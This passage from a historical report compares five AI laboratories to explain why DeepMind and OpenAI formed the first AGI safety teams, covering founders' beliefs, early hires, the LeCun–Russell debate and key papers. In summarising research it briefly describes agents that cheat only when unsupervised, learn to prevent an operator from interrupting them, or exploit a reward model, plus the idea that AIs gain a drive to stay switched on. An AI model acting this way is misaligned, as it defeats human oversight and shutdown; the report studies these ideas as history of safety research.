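# Google Brain, Facebook AI Research and Microsoft Research as comparison cases for early AI safety teams

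## Five AI laboratories and what counts as an early safety team

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at about human level or above. No laboratory had built such a system in the 2010s, but some researchers were already studying how one might act against its makers' intentions and how to prevent that. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, a non-profit that opened in December 2015, each had a research team on the subject before either sold much. Google Brain, Facebook AI Research (FAIR) and Microsoft Research were about as strong in AI but were part of companies with huge products. This report uses these three as comparison laboratories to test explanations of why the first safety teams arose where they did.

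The field was small at the time. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) still described it as "emerging" and covered its known problems, proposed designs and policy questions in about twenty pages. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described AI safety as a young community with no conference of its own, whose members met at workshops attached to the large machine-learning conferences. Companies therefore had no industry practice to copy when they set up safety teams in the middle of the decade, and a team depended on someone at the company wanting one.

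### The five laboratories

| Laboratory | Began | Founders or first head | Owner | Declared aim | Closeness to products, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Independent, then Google from 2014 | "Solve intelligence" | Sold only to Google companies |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman and Elon Musk (co-chairs), Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | None; a non-profit at its founding | AI that benefits humanity; later, safe AGI | No commercial product until June 2020 |
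| Google Brain | 2011 | Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado, Andrew Ng | Google | Make machines intelligent and improve people's lives | Models in Search, Translate and Photos |
| FAIR | 2013 | Yann LeCun (first director) | Facebook | Understand intelligence and build intelligent machines | Software and models in Facebook's main products |
| Microsoft Research | 1991 | Rick Rashid (first head), with Nathan Myhrvold and Bill Gates | Microsoft | Advance computing and move ideas into products | Technology in almost every Microsoft product |

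Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, dates DeepMind's start to 2010 and gives its original purpose as building general AI systems. A surviving copy of DeepMind's *Who We Are* page, from after Google bought the company, gives the year as 2011. DeepMind's source of income matters more here than the exact year. *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, published by ITPro, reports that DeepMind sold only to Google companies and made its first profit, £43.8 million, in 2020. Its research reached the public through Google, which used DeepMind's speech model WaveNet for the voice of Google Assistant.

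OpenAI began with about $1 billion in pledges, but its founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the first few years. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the launch post, OpenAI (2015), that human-level AI could do society great good or great damage, and that a leading laboratory should be able to put a good outcome ahead of its own interest. The founders wanted AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely", according to the text Conn (2015) reproduced on launch day in *OpenAI Announced*, but the version now on OpenAI's site lacks that qualification. On an early mission page, from when it had 60 research staff, OpenAI gave a more definite goal, which was to build safe AGI and spread its benefits.

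Google Brain started at X, Google's unit for speculative projects, to explore what modern AI could do for the company's products. But Dean (2017) wrote in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* that researchers set their own agendas and that much of the team worked on advancing machine learning in general. According to Google's page on the team's mission, they also decided for themselves how closely to work with existing products. So a Brain researcher who wanted to study AGI safety could probably have done so. A team, however, also needs a budget to hire people, which the freedom to choose a topic doesn't provide.

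FAIR's aim was closer to DeepMind's than its place inside a social network company might suggest. Facebook (2019) named building systems with human-level intelligence as one of the group's founding goals. LeCun, whom the Simons Foundation's *Yann LeCun* page lists as founding director, arrived in late 2013. By the group's fifth anniversary, Facebook was using FAIR's programming framework PyTorch in products with billions of users, its text classifier in 19 languages, and its vision research in tools for detecting objectionable content.

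Microsoft Research is older and broader than the other laboratories. Microsoft (2011) counted more than 850 researchers in over 60 fields at the laboratory's twentieth anniversary, so AI was only part of its work. Knies's *20th Anniversary Gets a Fitting Finale* reports that Rashid described the mission as advancing the state of the art, getting good ideas into products quickly, and making sure that Microsoft has a future.

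### Whose beliefs count

The word "founder" means different things across these five cases. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI set up whole organisations, chose their purposes and hired the first staff. The comparison laboratories were divisions of existing companies, and a division may have several people with some claim to the title, or no clear founder. Microsoft's own accounts differ. The 2011 anniversary post credited Gates, Rashid and Myhrvold together; Knies, writing about the same anniversary, credited Myhrvold; and the notice for a talk by Rashid, *Rick Rashid & Founding Microsoft Research*, presents Rashid as the founder. According to a Microsoft timeline, which reconciles these accounts fairly well, Myhrvold argued for a research laboratory in a 1990 memo to Gates and Steve Ballmer, and the company hired Rashid the next year to head it with Myhrvold.

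For a division, the relevant believer could be the founder of the parent company, the head of the laboratory or a senior researcher. The comparison has to record belief at all three levels because people at each level could do different things about it. The founder can pay for a team but may give little thought to what one research division studies. The head of a laboratory can hire. A senior researcher can start a project and recruit colleagues, but needs someone else's approval to make it permanent. Looking at one level alone would be misleading. For example, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) quotes Gates as being "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", which would make Microsoft a company with a worried founder, but Gates had long since stopped running the company when he said this.

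A *risk belief* is a leader's stated view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that work to prevent this should begin now. The definition requires both parts because a leader who thinks AGI is dangerous but a century away has no obvious reason to fund a team this year. A general expression of concern, such as Gates's, leaves open whether anybody should start work. The date of the statement also matters, because if a leader first voiced the fear after the team existed, the team may have persuaded the leader.

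### Four tests for a safety team

An *AGI safety team* consists of named staff with a continuing remit to study how advanced AI could act against its makers' intentions and how to prevent it. Four tests follow from this:

1. Identifiable people do the work as part of their job.
2. Their remit outlasts any single project.
3. They have published an agenda that concerns advanced AI, meaning systems well beyond those of the day.
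4. Management backs them, with posts, money or the open involvement of a senior leader.

DeepMind meets all four criteria by late 2018, as two of its papers illustrate. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small simulated environments in which a learning agent earns a reward. Each environment also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether it behaved as its designers wanted. When the reward and the performance function agree, the problem is robustness, because the agent is rewarded for the right behavior but may fail when conditions change. When they differ, the problem is specification, because the agent can earn a high reward by doing something nobody wanted. In the "absent supervisor" problem, for example, an agent may learn to cheat only when nobody is watching.

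A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a full agenda. A person would give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model would learn from this feedback what the person wants, and the agent would then train by trial and error to satisfy the reward model. For tasks too complicated for a person to judge unaided, agents already trained this way would help the person evaluate the next one. The plan assumes that a machine can learn human intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues did not promise success, but they wanted methods that would still work for agents with superhuman ability across many domains, though no product in 2018 needed such methods.

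Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote both papers, which is good evidence of management backing. Leike, Martic and Everitt also worked on both, which suggests a lasting remit. DeepMind had by then begun to organise safety separately from ethics. Its page *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* describes technical safety teams alongside an Ethics & Society team of ethicists and policy researchers. The present-day successor, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, is a clearer case. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, introduce their team as Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI.

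Google Brain is a borderline case. Google's *Machine Learning Algorithms and Techniques* page lists "AI safety" among the team's recent research achievements, alongside reinforcement learning and the software library TensorFlow. This shows that the team researched safety, but not that it had a group responsible for it. OpenAI is hard to classify for a different reason, because a laboratory whose whole mission is safe AGI can look like one large safety team. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* offers it as an example of a safety-oriented laboratory. But most of a laboratory's staff may be working to make AI more capable, so a mission statement is not enough to identify a safety team without named people assigned specifically to safety.

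Three other activities resemble an AGI safety team and need separating from it.

Responsible-AI work deals with harms of present systems, such as unfairness, privacy loss, toxic output and lack of explanation. The 2016 paper *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, on fairness in automated decisions, is a clear case from Google's list. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them, is borderline. Google Brain's researchers studied them as a flaw in existing image classifiers, while the DeepMind gridworlds include adversaries among the safety problems of intelligent agents. The technical subject can be much the same in both, so the classification has to rest on the researchers' purpose.

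A single paper or study shows that some people cared about AI safety at one moment. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which had authors from Google Brain and elsewhere, is a clear example. The 2008–2009 panel on long-term AI futures, which Horvitz and Selman describe in *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features* on Microsoft Research's site, is a borderline case because it involved far more people than a paper usually does and lasted longer, but it ended.

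Ethics boards review or advise on what other people build. Microsoft's Aether committee is a clear example. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council is a borderline case because it covers the same subject as a safety team, but its role is advisory. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Legg leads the council, which analyses AGI risk and recommends safety measures.

All four tests rely on the public record. GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and its 2017 predecessor share this weakness, since they rated projects' engagement with safety from published information alone. The tests would miss a group that worked quietly inside Google or Microsoft and published nothing. This probably biases the comparison towards OpenAI and DeepMind, whose leaders had reason to advertise their safety work. The bias is unlikely to be large for Brain and FAIR,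 whose researchers published freely.

### The puzzle and the method

*Pre-product* means dating from before a laboratory earned substantial revenue from selling its own AI systems to outside customers. OpenAI's pre-product period ended on 11 June 2020, when the company opened access to its language models (OpenAI, 2020), a release it later called its first commercial product. DeepMind was pre-product for the whole decade, since payments from sister companies are not sales to outsiders. The term fits the comparison laboratories less well. None of them ran a substantial business under its own name, but their parent companies put their research into products on an enormous scale, so closeness to the parent's products is the better measure for them.

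There are two competing explanations for the early teams. On the *founder-belief account*, founders feared what AGI might do, so they hired people to work on the problem before any customer asked. On the *commercial-demand account*, safety research grew because companies needed its methods to make products usable. Even DeepMind's own agenda offers some support for the second account. Leike and colleagues open that 2018 paper with the practical obstacle that games come with a score, while real tasks such as answering emails do not. A developer who wants a useful system must therefore find a way to convey what the user wants.

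If product needs of this sort drive safety research, the laboratories nearest to products should have had such teams first. Microsoft Research was passing technology to Windows and Office by 1995, and Google Brain's systems helped to rank search results and place advertisements. Yet the early teams appeared at the two laboratories with the least to sell. A defender of the commercial-demand account can reply that these products created little demand for safety research because their success was easy to measure. An advertising system, for example, can aim for clicks, which can be counted without a theory of human intentions. This may well be right, but it narrows the account to products whose success is hard to measure, and few such AI products were on sale before 2020.

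The comparison of the five laboratories uses John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which takes cases that are alike in most respects but have different outcomes, and treats whatever else differs between them as the candidate cause. DeepMind and Google Brain after 2014 are the closest pair, since they had the same owner and used much the same techniques in the same decade. The method requires that nothing else relevant differs, which is seldom true of real organisations. DeepMind and OpenAI had founders who were worried about AI, but they also began as independent organisations and openly aimed to build general AI. Any such feature could be a *confounder*, a third factor that is associated with both the supposed cause and the effect and could explain the link between them. FAIR's founders also wanted human-level intelligence, so including it offers some chance of separating the effect of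 that aim from the effect of worry. Even with only five cases, the method can count against simple claims. If even one laboratory had strong researchers, rich owners and large products but no safety team, then those three things together were not enough to produce one.

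## The view that founders' fears created the first safety teams: DeepMind and OpenAI

In November 2015, while planning what became OpenAI, Musk wrote to Altman that if AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". This is a participant's own statement of the founder-belief account. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) describes the email, which is among the exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. The nearest equivalent for DeepMind is in *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people. It reports that the founders thought their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world.

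Both passages explain why people started a laboratory, but the account could be right about that and still be wrong about why safety teams formed. For a team to form, a founder has to believe that AI poses a risk, and someone then has to hire people for safety work, protect their budget while they produce nothing the laboratory can sell, and let them publish an agenda about advanced AI. A frightened founder might instead set up a board, call for regulation or try to build AGI before anyone less careful does.

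One objection is that founders describe their motives favourably afterwards. What they wrote at the time should therefore count for more than what they later told reporters or juries, and anything that required a sacrifice from them should count most. Even statements from the time need some care, because a founder writing in 2015 was often asking the reader for money or trying to recruit staff.

### DeepMind's founders

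Legg has the longest record. In a 2009 blog post, Legg criticised the idea that only a single, centrally coordinated effort to design a provably correct AGI could be safe, and said that betting on one such project was almost certain to fail. Legg instead proposed a parent organisation that would fund several promising teams and work out general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

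Two years later, when DeepMind was already running, Legg answered questions about AI risk for the blogging site LessWrong. Legg estimated a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. TIME's 2023 profile of Legg cites this interview for the 2028 estimate. Legg also ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Legg put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at perhaps 5% or perhaps 50%, since nobody had a good estimate.

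Legg's view was mostly a risk belief in the full sense, which includes the view that work should start now. He thought the problem needed much more money than it was getting. But when the interviewer asked whether researchers should solve safety before attempting AGI, Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem. He thought some theoretical questions were already worth studying, but that abstract analysis would be shaky until people knew what an AGI would look like. Someone with these views would not necessarily have hired a safety team in 2010.

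Legg had little to gain in reputation from these statements, since most AI researchers at the time dismissed such predictions, but some people were sympathetic. According to Metz and colleagues, all three DeepMind founders had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and leading figure in the community around LessWrong. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who, with his firm, invested about £1.4 million in the company. A possible alternative explanation is therefore that Legg wanted to appeal to safety-minded investors, but he wrote his 2009 post before DeepMind received any of this money.

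The evidence about Hassabis and Suleyman is later and less direct. Metz and colleagues recount a lunch at SpaceX, around 2012, where Musk explained his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not considered this, and he soon invested in DeepMind. At least one of the two men probably told this story many times before it was published.

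The sale to Google is better evidence, because the founders seem to have given up money for their principles. They set two conditions for any buyer: nobody could put DeepMind's technology to military use, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Google offered $650 million. According to Metz and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger personal payout but refused the conditions, and DeepMind went to Google. Founders who only wanted to sound responsible would have had a strong reason to take Facebook's offer, though other things could have drawn them to Google. The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room at SpaceX. The conditions required oversight, not safety research or a safety team, but the founders had evidently thought about who should control an AGI before they had anything close to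 one.

### DeepMind's first safety papers and hires

It is unclear when DeepMind's safety team began. The earliest firm dates for its work are from 2016, but TIME writes, in a passage about the company's founding in 2010, that Legg has led the AGI safety team "since then", which would make the team as old as DeepMind.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came first. The wiki *Timeline of DeepMind* dates the work to 3 June 2016. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors, but its operator stops it and brings it inside whenever it rains. The interruptions reduce its reward from working outdoors, so it may learn to stay inside even in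 good weather. A more capable agent might learn to prevent the operator from stopping it. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the behaviour that would be best if interruptions never happened. They proved that one standard algorithm, Q-learning, already has this property under suitable conditions, because it updates its estimates using the best action available next, whatever action the operator forces on it. Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the action actually taken and needs a small change to gain the property.

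No product in 2016 needed a proof of this kind, and people who fear AGI do worry about robots that resist being switched off. But this was a single paper, and one of its two authors worked outside the company.

Late in the same year, Business Insider reported that Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega had joined DeepMind's AI safety group. This is clear evidence that the group existed before they arrived, though the reporter could not establish when it had formed. DeepMind was hiring people who already worried about advanced AI. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. Leike was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, led by Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger widely known. All three later co-wrote "AI Safety Gridworlds" (November 2017) with Orseau and Legg.

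Legg's part in hiring also fits the account. Legg told TIME about raising AGI and its risks with job applicants to "see how they react to it", because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. If Legg regularly screened applicants this way, DeepMind's staff would have been unusually open to safety research by the time a team asked for positions. Legg described this practice years later, but Ibrahim's recollection supports it somewhat.

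This leaves a gap of five or six years between the founders' belief and the first dated safety work. Legg's plan explains the gap fairly well. In 2011 he thought AGI would be close when a machine could learn a wide range of games from what it saw and transfer what it had learned between them. DeepMind then built a system that learned to play Atari games, which met part of this description, and in 2016 its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players. By then, a founder who wanted to wait for something concrete had more reason to hire. DeepMind may also have had more money and staff by 2016, or the subject may have become respectable. OpenAI made its first dated safety hire that year too, and Google Brain researchers published their best-known safety paper. Founders' beliefs may explain which companies set up teams, but the timing probably depended partly on developments across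 the field.

### What OpenAI's founders feared in 2015

OpenAI's founders left many more documents, thanks largely to the lawsuit. They were not all afraid of the same thing.

Altman had said the most in public. In February 2015, Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It argued that such a machine might wipe people out without malice, while pursuing some other goal that required resources they were using. Altman admitted that the date was very uncertain, but called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the danger because it seemed far off. The second post, reprinted in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, proposed regulation. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, and had no AI laboratory to promote.

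Three months later, on 25 May, Altman suggested a different remedy in an email to Musk, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. In June he proposed a laboratory of seven to ten people to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

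Musk feared catastrophe, and the emails repeatedly describe one version of it, in which Google's DeepMind builds AGI and a few people control it. Musk first suggested naming the laboratory Freemind, to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. Metz and colleagues trace some of this to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page at Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Page looked forward to a future in which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win.

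It is harder to tell what Sutskever and Brockman feared. They signed the December 2015 launch post, which warned of the damage human-level AI could do, but their earliest individual remarks on risk in the published emails date from 2016. Brockman's messages from November 2015 are mostly about recruitment. He wanted the launch text to appeal to researchers and to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning" rather than any one company. Musk, too, told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. The launch post is therefore weak evidence of what its signatories privately feared.

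Critics distinguished the fear of an AI monopoly from the fear of AI itself. At OpenAI's launch, Altman told an interviewer that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published within a week, objected that this plan assumed people would be able to use a powerful AI and overlooked the control problem, which is how to make the AI do what its makers intend. The essay also considered a "hard takeoff", in which AI quickly goes from well below human ability to far above it. A careful developer would want to stop and test before that point, but if the research were public, a careless one could take it and go ahead.

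In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the emails sent Musk the essay, and Sutskever answered it. He accepted that openness would help an unscrupulous developer if there were a hard takeoff and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, so he thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that publishing everything was useful in the meantime for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". In March, Brockman drafted a similar answer for a journalist, adding that OpenAI might hold back a potentially dangerous technology and did not have all the answers.

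The difference matters a great deal to the founder-belief account, because an AGI safety team works on the control problem. A founder who mainly fears that Google will own AGI has good reason to start a rival laboratory, hire the best people and move fast, but no special reason to fund work on that problem. Altman's blog post did express a fear of the machine itself, but in the 2015 emails safety is mostly a question of who makes the decisions. In October Altman proposed a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he proposed a bylaw requiring the main board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Nobody in that year's published messages proposes hiring a group of safety researchers.

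In 2026 some of the same people gave evidence at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. The Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Musk told the court he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI and had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google. Brockman testified that the mission had always come first. Sutskever said he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The judge remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said Musk called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, and that the jury sided with Altman.

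All of these witnesses had an interest in how their motives looked. Musk's worry about Google is believable because it appears throughout emails from 2015 and 2016. Sutskever made a real financial sacrifice, if the figure is right, but people also accept lower pay to work on exciting problems with colleagues they admire. The testimony doesn't add much evidence about who wanted a safety team.

### OpenAI's safety team

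OpenAI's first identifiable safety researcher was Dario Amodei, who moved from Google Brain in July 2016, about seven months after OpenAI's launch. In its staff announcement that August, OpenAI mentioned his work on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and on a speech-recognition system. In a 2016 *Team update*, Brockman introduced Paul Christiano as a PhD student at Berkeley who had written extensively about AI safety. A later *Team update*, from when OpenAI had 45 people, lists Christiano among former interns who had joined full-time, so he made that move between August 2016 and July 2017.

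OpenAI certainly had a safety team by July 2017, though a tiny one. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei described it as "myself and Paul Christiano", with a third person due in a few weeks. OpenAI had about 55 staff, so the team made up less than 4% of a laboratory whose founders had called safety a first-class requirement. But Amodei said many colleagues thought in terms of eventually reaching AGI and supported safety work.

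Amodei's beliefs were more moderate than Musk's or Altman's. Amodei thought an AGI could in principle destroy humanity if its makers handled safety badly enough, but did not think this was the likely outcome. He thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer, and saw safety research as a precaution, like installing a fire alarm. He had joined OpenAI because it had talented researchers and was a good environment for thinking about safety alongside other AI research. The founders deserve some credit for creating that environment. But Amodei, who led the safety team, arrived with a research programme, and perhaps OpenAI got the team partly because he wanted to run one.

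Sutskever's reports to Musk suggest what OpenAI's leaders were focused on. An update in June 2017 covers computing power, the video game Dota 2, robotics and agents that learn by competing with each other. It doesn't mention the safety team's most important early paper, which came out the same week, unless the paper was one of the "cool smaller projects" at the end. In July Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI: the best results in the field each year, 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, a staff of 200 by January 2020 and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The list doesn't include safety research. These were messages to a donor about resources, so the omission may not mean much, but they don't fit well with the idea that fear of AGI determined how the founders divided their budget.

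### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) was a collaboration between six researchers at the two laboratories, including Christiano and Amodei from OpenAI and Leike and Legg from DeepMind. It addresses the problem that most real tasks come without a score, which was also the starting point of DeepMind's 2018 agenda. Most people can recognise a backflip, but it is very difficult to write a reward function for one, meaning a rule that scores the robot's joint angles and speeds. An agent that trains on a slightly wrong function will learn a slightly wrong movement.

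The method, *learning from human preferences*, gets the reward function from people's choices:

1. The agent moves about in a simulation, at first more or less at random, and the system picks out pairs of short video clips of what it did.
2. A person watches each pair and judges which clip looks more like a backflip, or that they are about equal.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment of behaviour a score that fits these choices.
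4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to get as high a score as it can from the reward model. Its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats.

The third step uses a simple statistical model of choice. Let R(A) be the sum of the scores that the reward model gives to the moments in clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The model then predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

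P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

If the totals are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A's total is higher by one, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula. People only have to compare clips instead of marking each one out of ten, which they tend to do inconsistently.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The robot needed far more practice than the person reviewed, but the reward model could score the rest without human help.

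The experiment also showed how the method can fail, as Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. If people stop giving feedback while the agent is still learning, the agent can move on to behaviour that the reward model wasn't trained on. The model still gives confident scores, so the agent can end up doing something strange that the model rates highly but nobody wanted. The researchers therefore kept collecting comparisons during training. Leike considered the project a small step, and still wanted to know how much feedback such a system needs and when it should ask for more.

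The backflip experiment was safety research without a customer in a fairly strict sense, since neither laboratory had a product yet. Leike's long-term purpose was to find out what objective to give an AGI once someone builds one, and to let people who are not experts in reinforcement learning convey what they want. But Leike also mentioned a nearer use, solving practical tasks that had been too hard to specify. Like the 2018 agenda, the experiment also fits the commercial-demand account, so it can't by itself show why the laboratories paid for it.

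### Which steps from belief to team have evidence behind them

| Step | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Documented for Legg from 2009; mostly later accounts for Hassabis and Suleyman | Documented for Altman and Musk in 2015; thin for Sutskever and Brockman before 2016 |
| Hiring | Three named hires in late 2016; Legg's role in choosing them inferred | Amodei in July 2016, Christiano by July 2017; the founders' reasons inferred |
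| Protected budget | Inferred from Legg's involvement and the search for more staff | Inferred from two posts and a third on the way |
| Published agenda | Documented in 2017 and 2018 | Documented from 2017, beginning with the joint paper |

The two ends of the chain are well supported, but the middle is not. No known memo from a founder orders the creation of either team or gives it a fixed share of the budget. The inference is fairly safe for DeepMind because Legg was involved at nearly every step. Legg feared AGI before the company existed, talked to applicants about it, led the safety work and was an author on its papers. There is also some evidence about money. In 2018 Leike said that the field was limited most by a shortage of people with the right training and that DeepMind's team would love to hire more of them, so the team probably had management's permission to spend.

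At OpenAI, Altman and Musk had the most explicit fears, Brockman and Sutskever worked on building up the laboratory, and Amodei and Christiano did the safety research. Musk left in early 2018. The founders' fears clearly helped to create a place where safety researchers wanted to work, but it is less certain that they also caused the team to exist. OpenAI's non-profit form and the competition for staff could have had the same effect, since an unusual mission was one of the few things OpenAI could offer that Google could not. DeepMind's work for Google's products is another possible motive for creating a safety team there.

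The two laboratories are also less independent than they appear when listed as separate cases. Musk had invested in DeepMind, hosted its ethics board and then co-founded OpenAI largely in reaction to it. Altman recommended Bostrom's book in the February 2015 post, and DeepMind hired Leike from the circle around Bostrom. By 2017 the two safety teams were writing papers together, and Amodei considered the laboratories' focus on safety much the same. A small group of people who knew one another and had read the same books could have produced both teams. If so, DeepMind and OpenAI are weaker evidence that a founder's fear leads to a safety team than two independent cases would be.

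## The view that safety needs no separate team: Yann LeCun and Facebook AI Research

FAIR is probably the most useful comparison laboratory for testing the founder-belief account, because it had the same aim as DeepMind, human-level AI, but its leaders did not share Legg's fear of it. LeCun answered questions about AI risk for years and argued in public with people who had spent much of their careers on it. He thought engineers would make advanced AI safe in the course of building it, as they do with cars and aircraft. If he was right, a laboratory doesn't need a separate safety team, and in the 2010s such a team would have had little to work on.

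### LeCun's argument and the replies to it

LeCun's first premise is that AGI is far away. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in May 2014, a reader asked whether Yudkowsky's work on "friendly" AI was premature. LeCun replied that people were still "very, very far" from building machines intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence. He wrote that there was time to think, but also called it a problem "we have to take very seriously". FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* includes his warning not to be fooled by anyone who claims to have a solution to AGI. Three years later he still expected human-level machines to take decades, as Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*.

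Many of the people LeCun disagreed with also thought that any danger was probably decades off. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) that he and Bostrom had been saying this too. A long wait is a reason to put off safety research only if early research would be wasted, so LeCun's argument also requires a premise about when useful work can begin.

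The second premise is that a catastrophe would take many design errors at once. In a half-joking Facebook post from February 2016, LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off.

The premise relies on multiplying probabilities. Suppose a disaster needs three mistakes, each with a one in ten chance of happening. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. But if a single misunderstanding by the designers would produce all three, the chance is one in ten. The premise therefore depends on design errors being largely independent, and the post gives no reason to think they are.

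Muehlhauser's main objection was that LeCun wrote about a malevolent AGI, when Muehlhauser knew of nobody who was worried about malevolence. The worry was that an AGI would have goals whose pursuit harmed people as a side effect. To explain how this could happen, Muehlhauser quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell said that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the rest to extreme values. This is bad if people care about any of those variables.

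Suppose, for example, that a machine divides 10 units of water between a factory, which gets *x*, and a town, which gets *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10. Its score is the factory's output, which rises with *x*, so the best choice is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0. The town gets nothing because only the factory's water raises the score, not because the machine is hostile to the town. One omission produced this result, whereas LeCun expected a disaster to need many mistakes. LeCun could fairly answer that any competent engineer would reserve some water for the town. The disagreement is then about whether engineers can think of everything that matters before a powerful machine starts acting on their instructions.

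LeCun's third premise is that machines will have no drive to dominate unless someone gives them one. "The will to dominate is a very human one", he wrote in a Quora session, apparently in mid-2016, which City A.M. covered in *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*. He developed the point with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They added that even among animals, intelligence often occurs without a drive to dominate. Orangutans, for example, are clever but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun considered weapons, lost jobs and growing inequality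 more worrying than an accidental takeover.

This is a good answer to *The Terminator*, but Russell's argument does not depend on instinct. When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Russell, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and others replied. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on.

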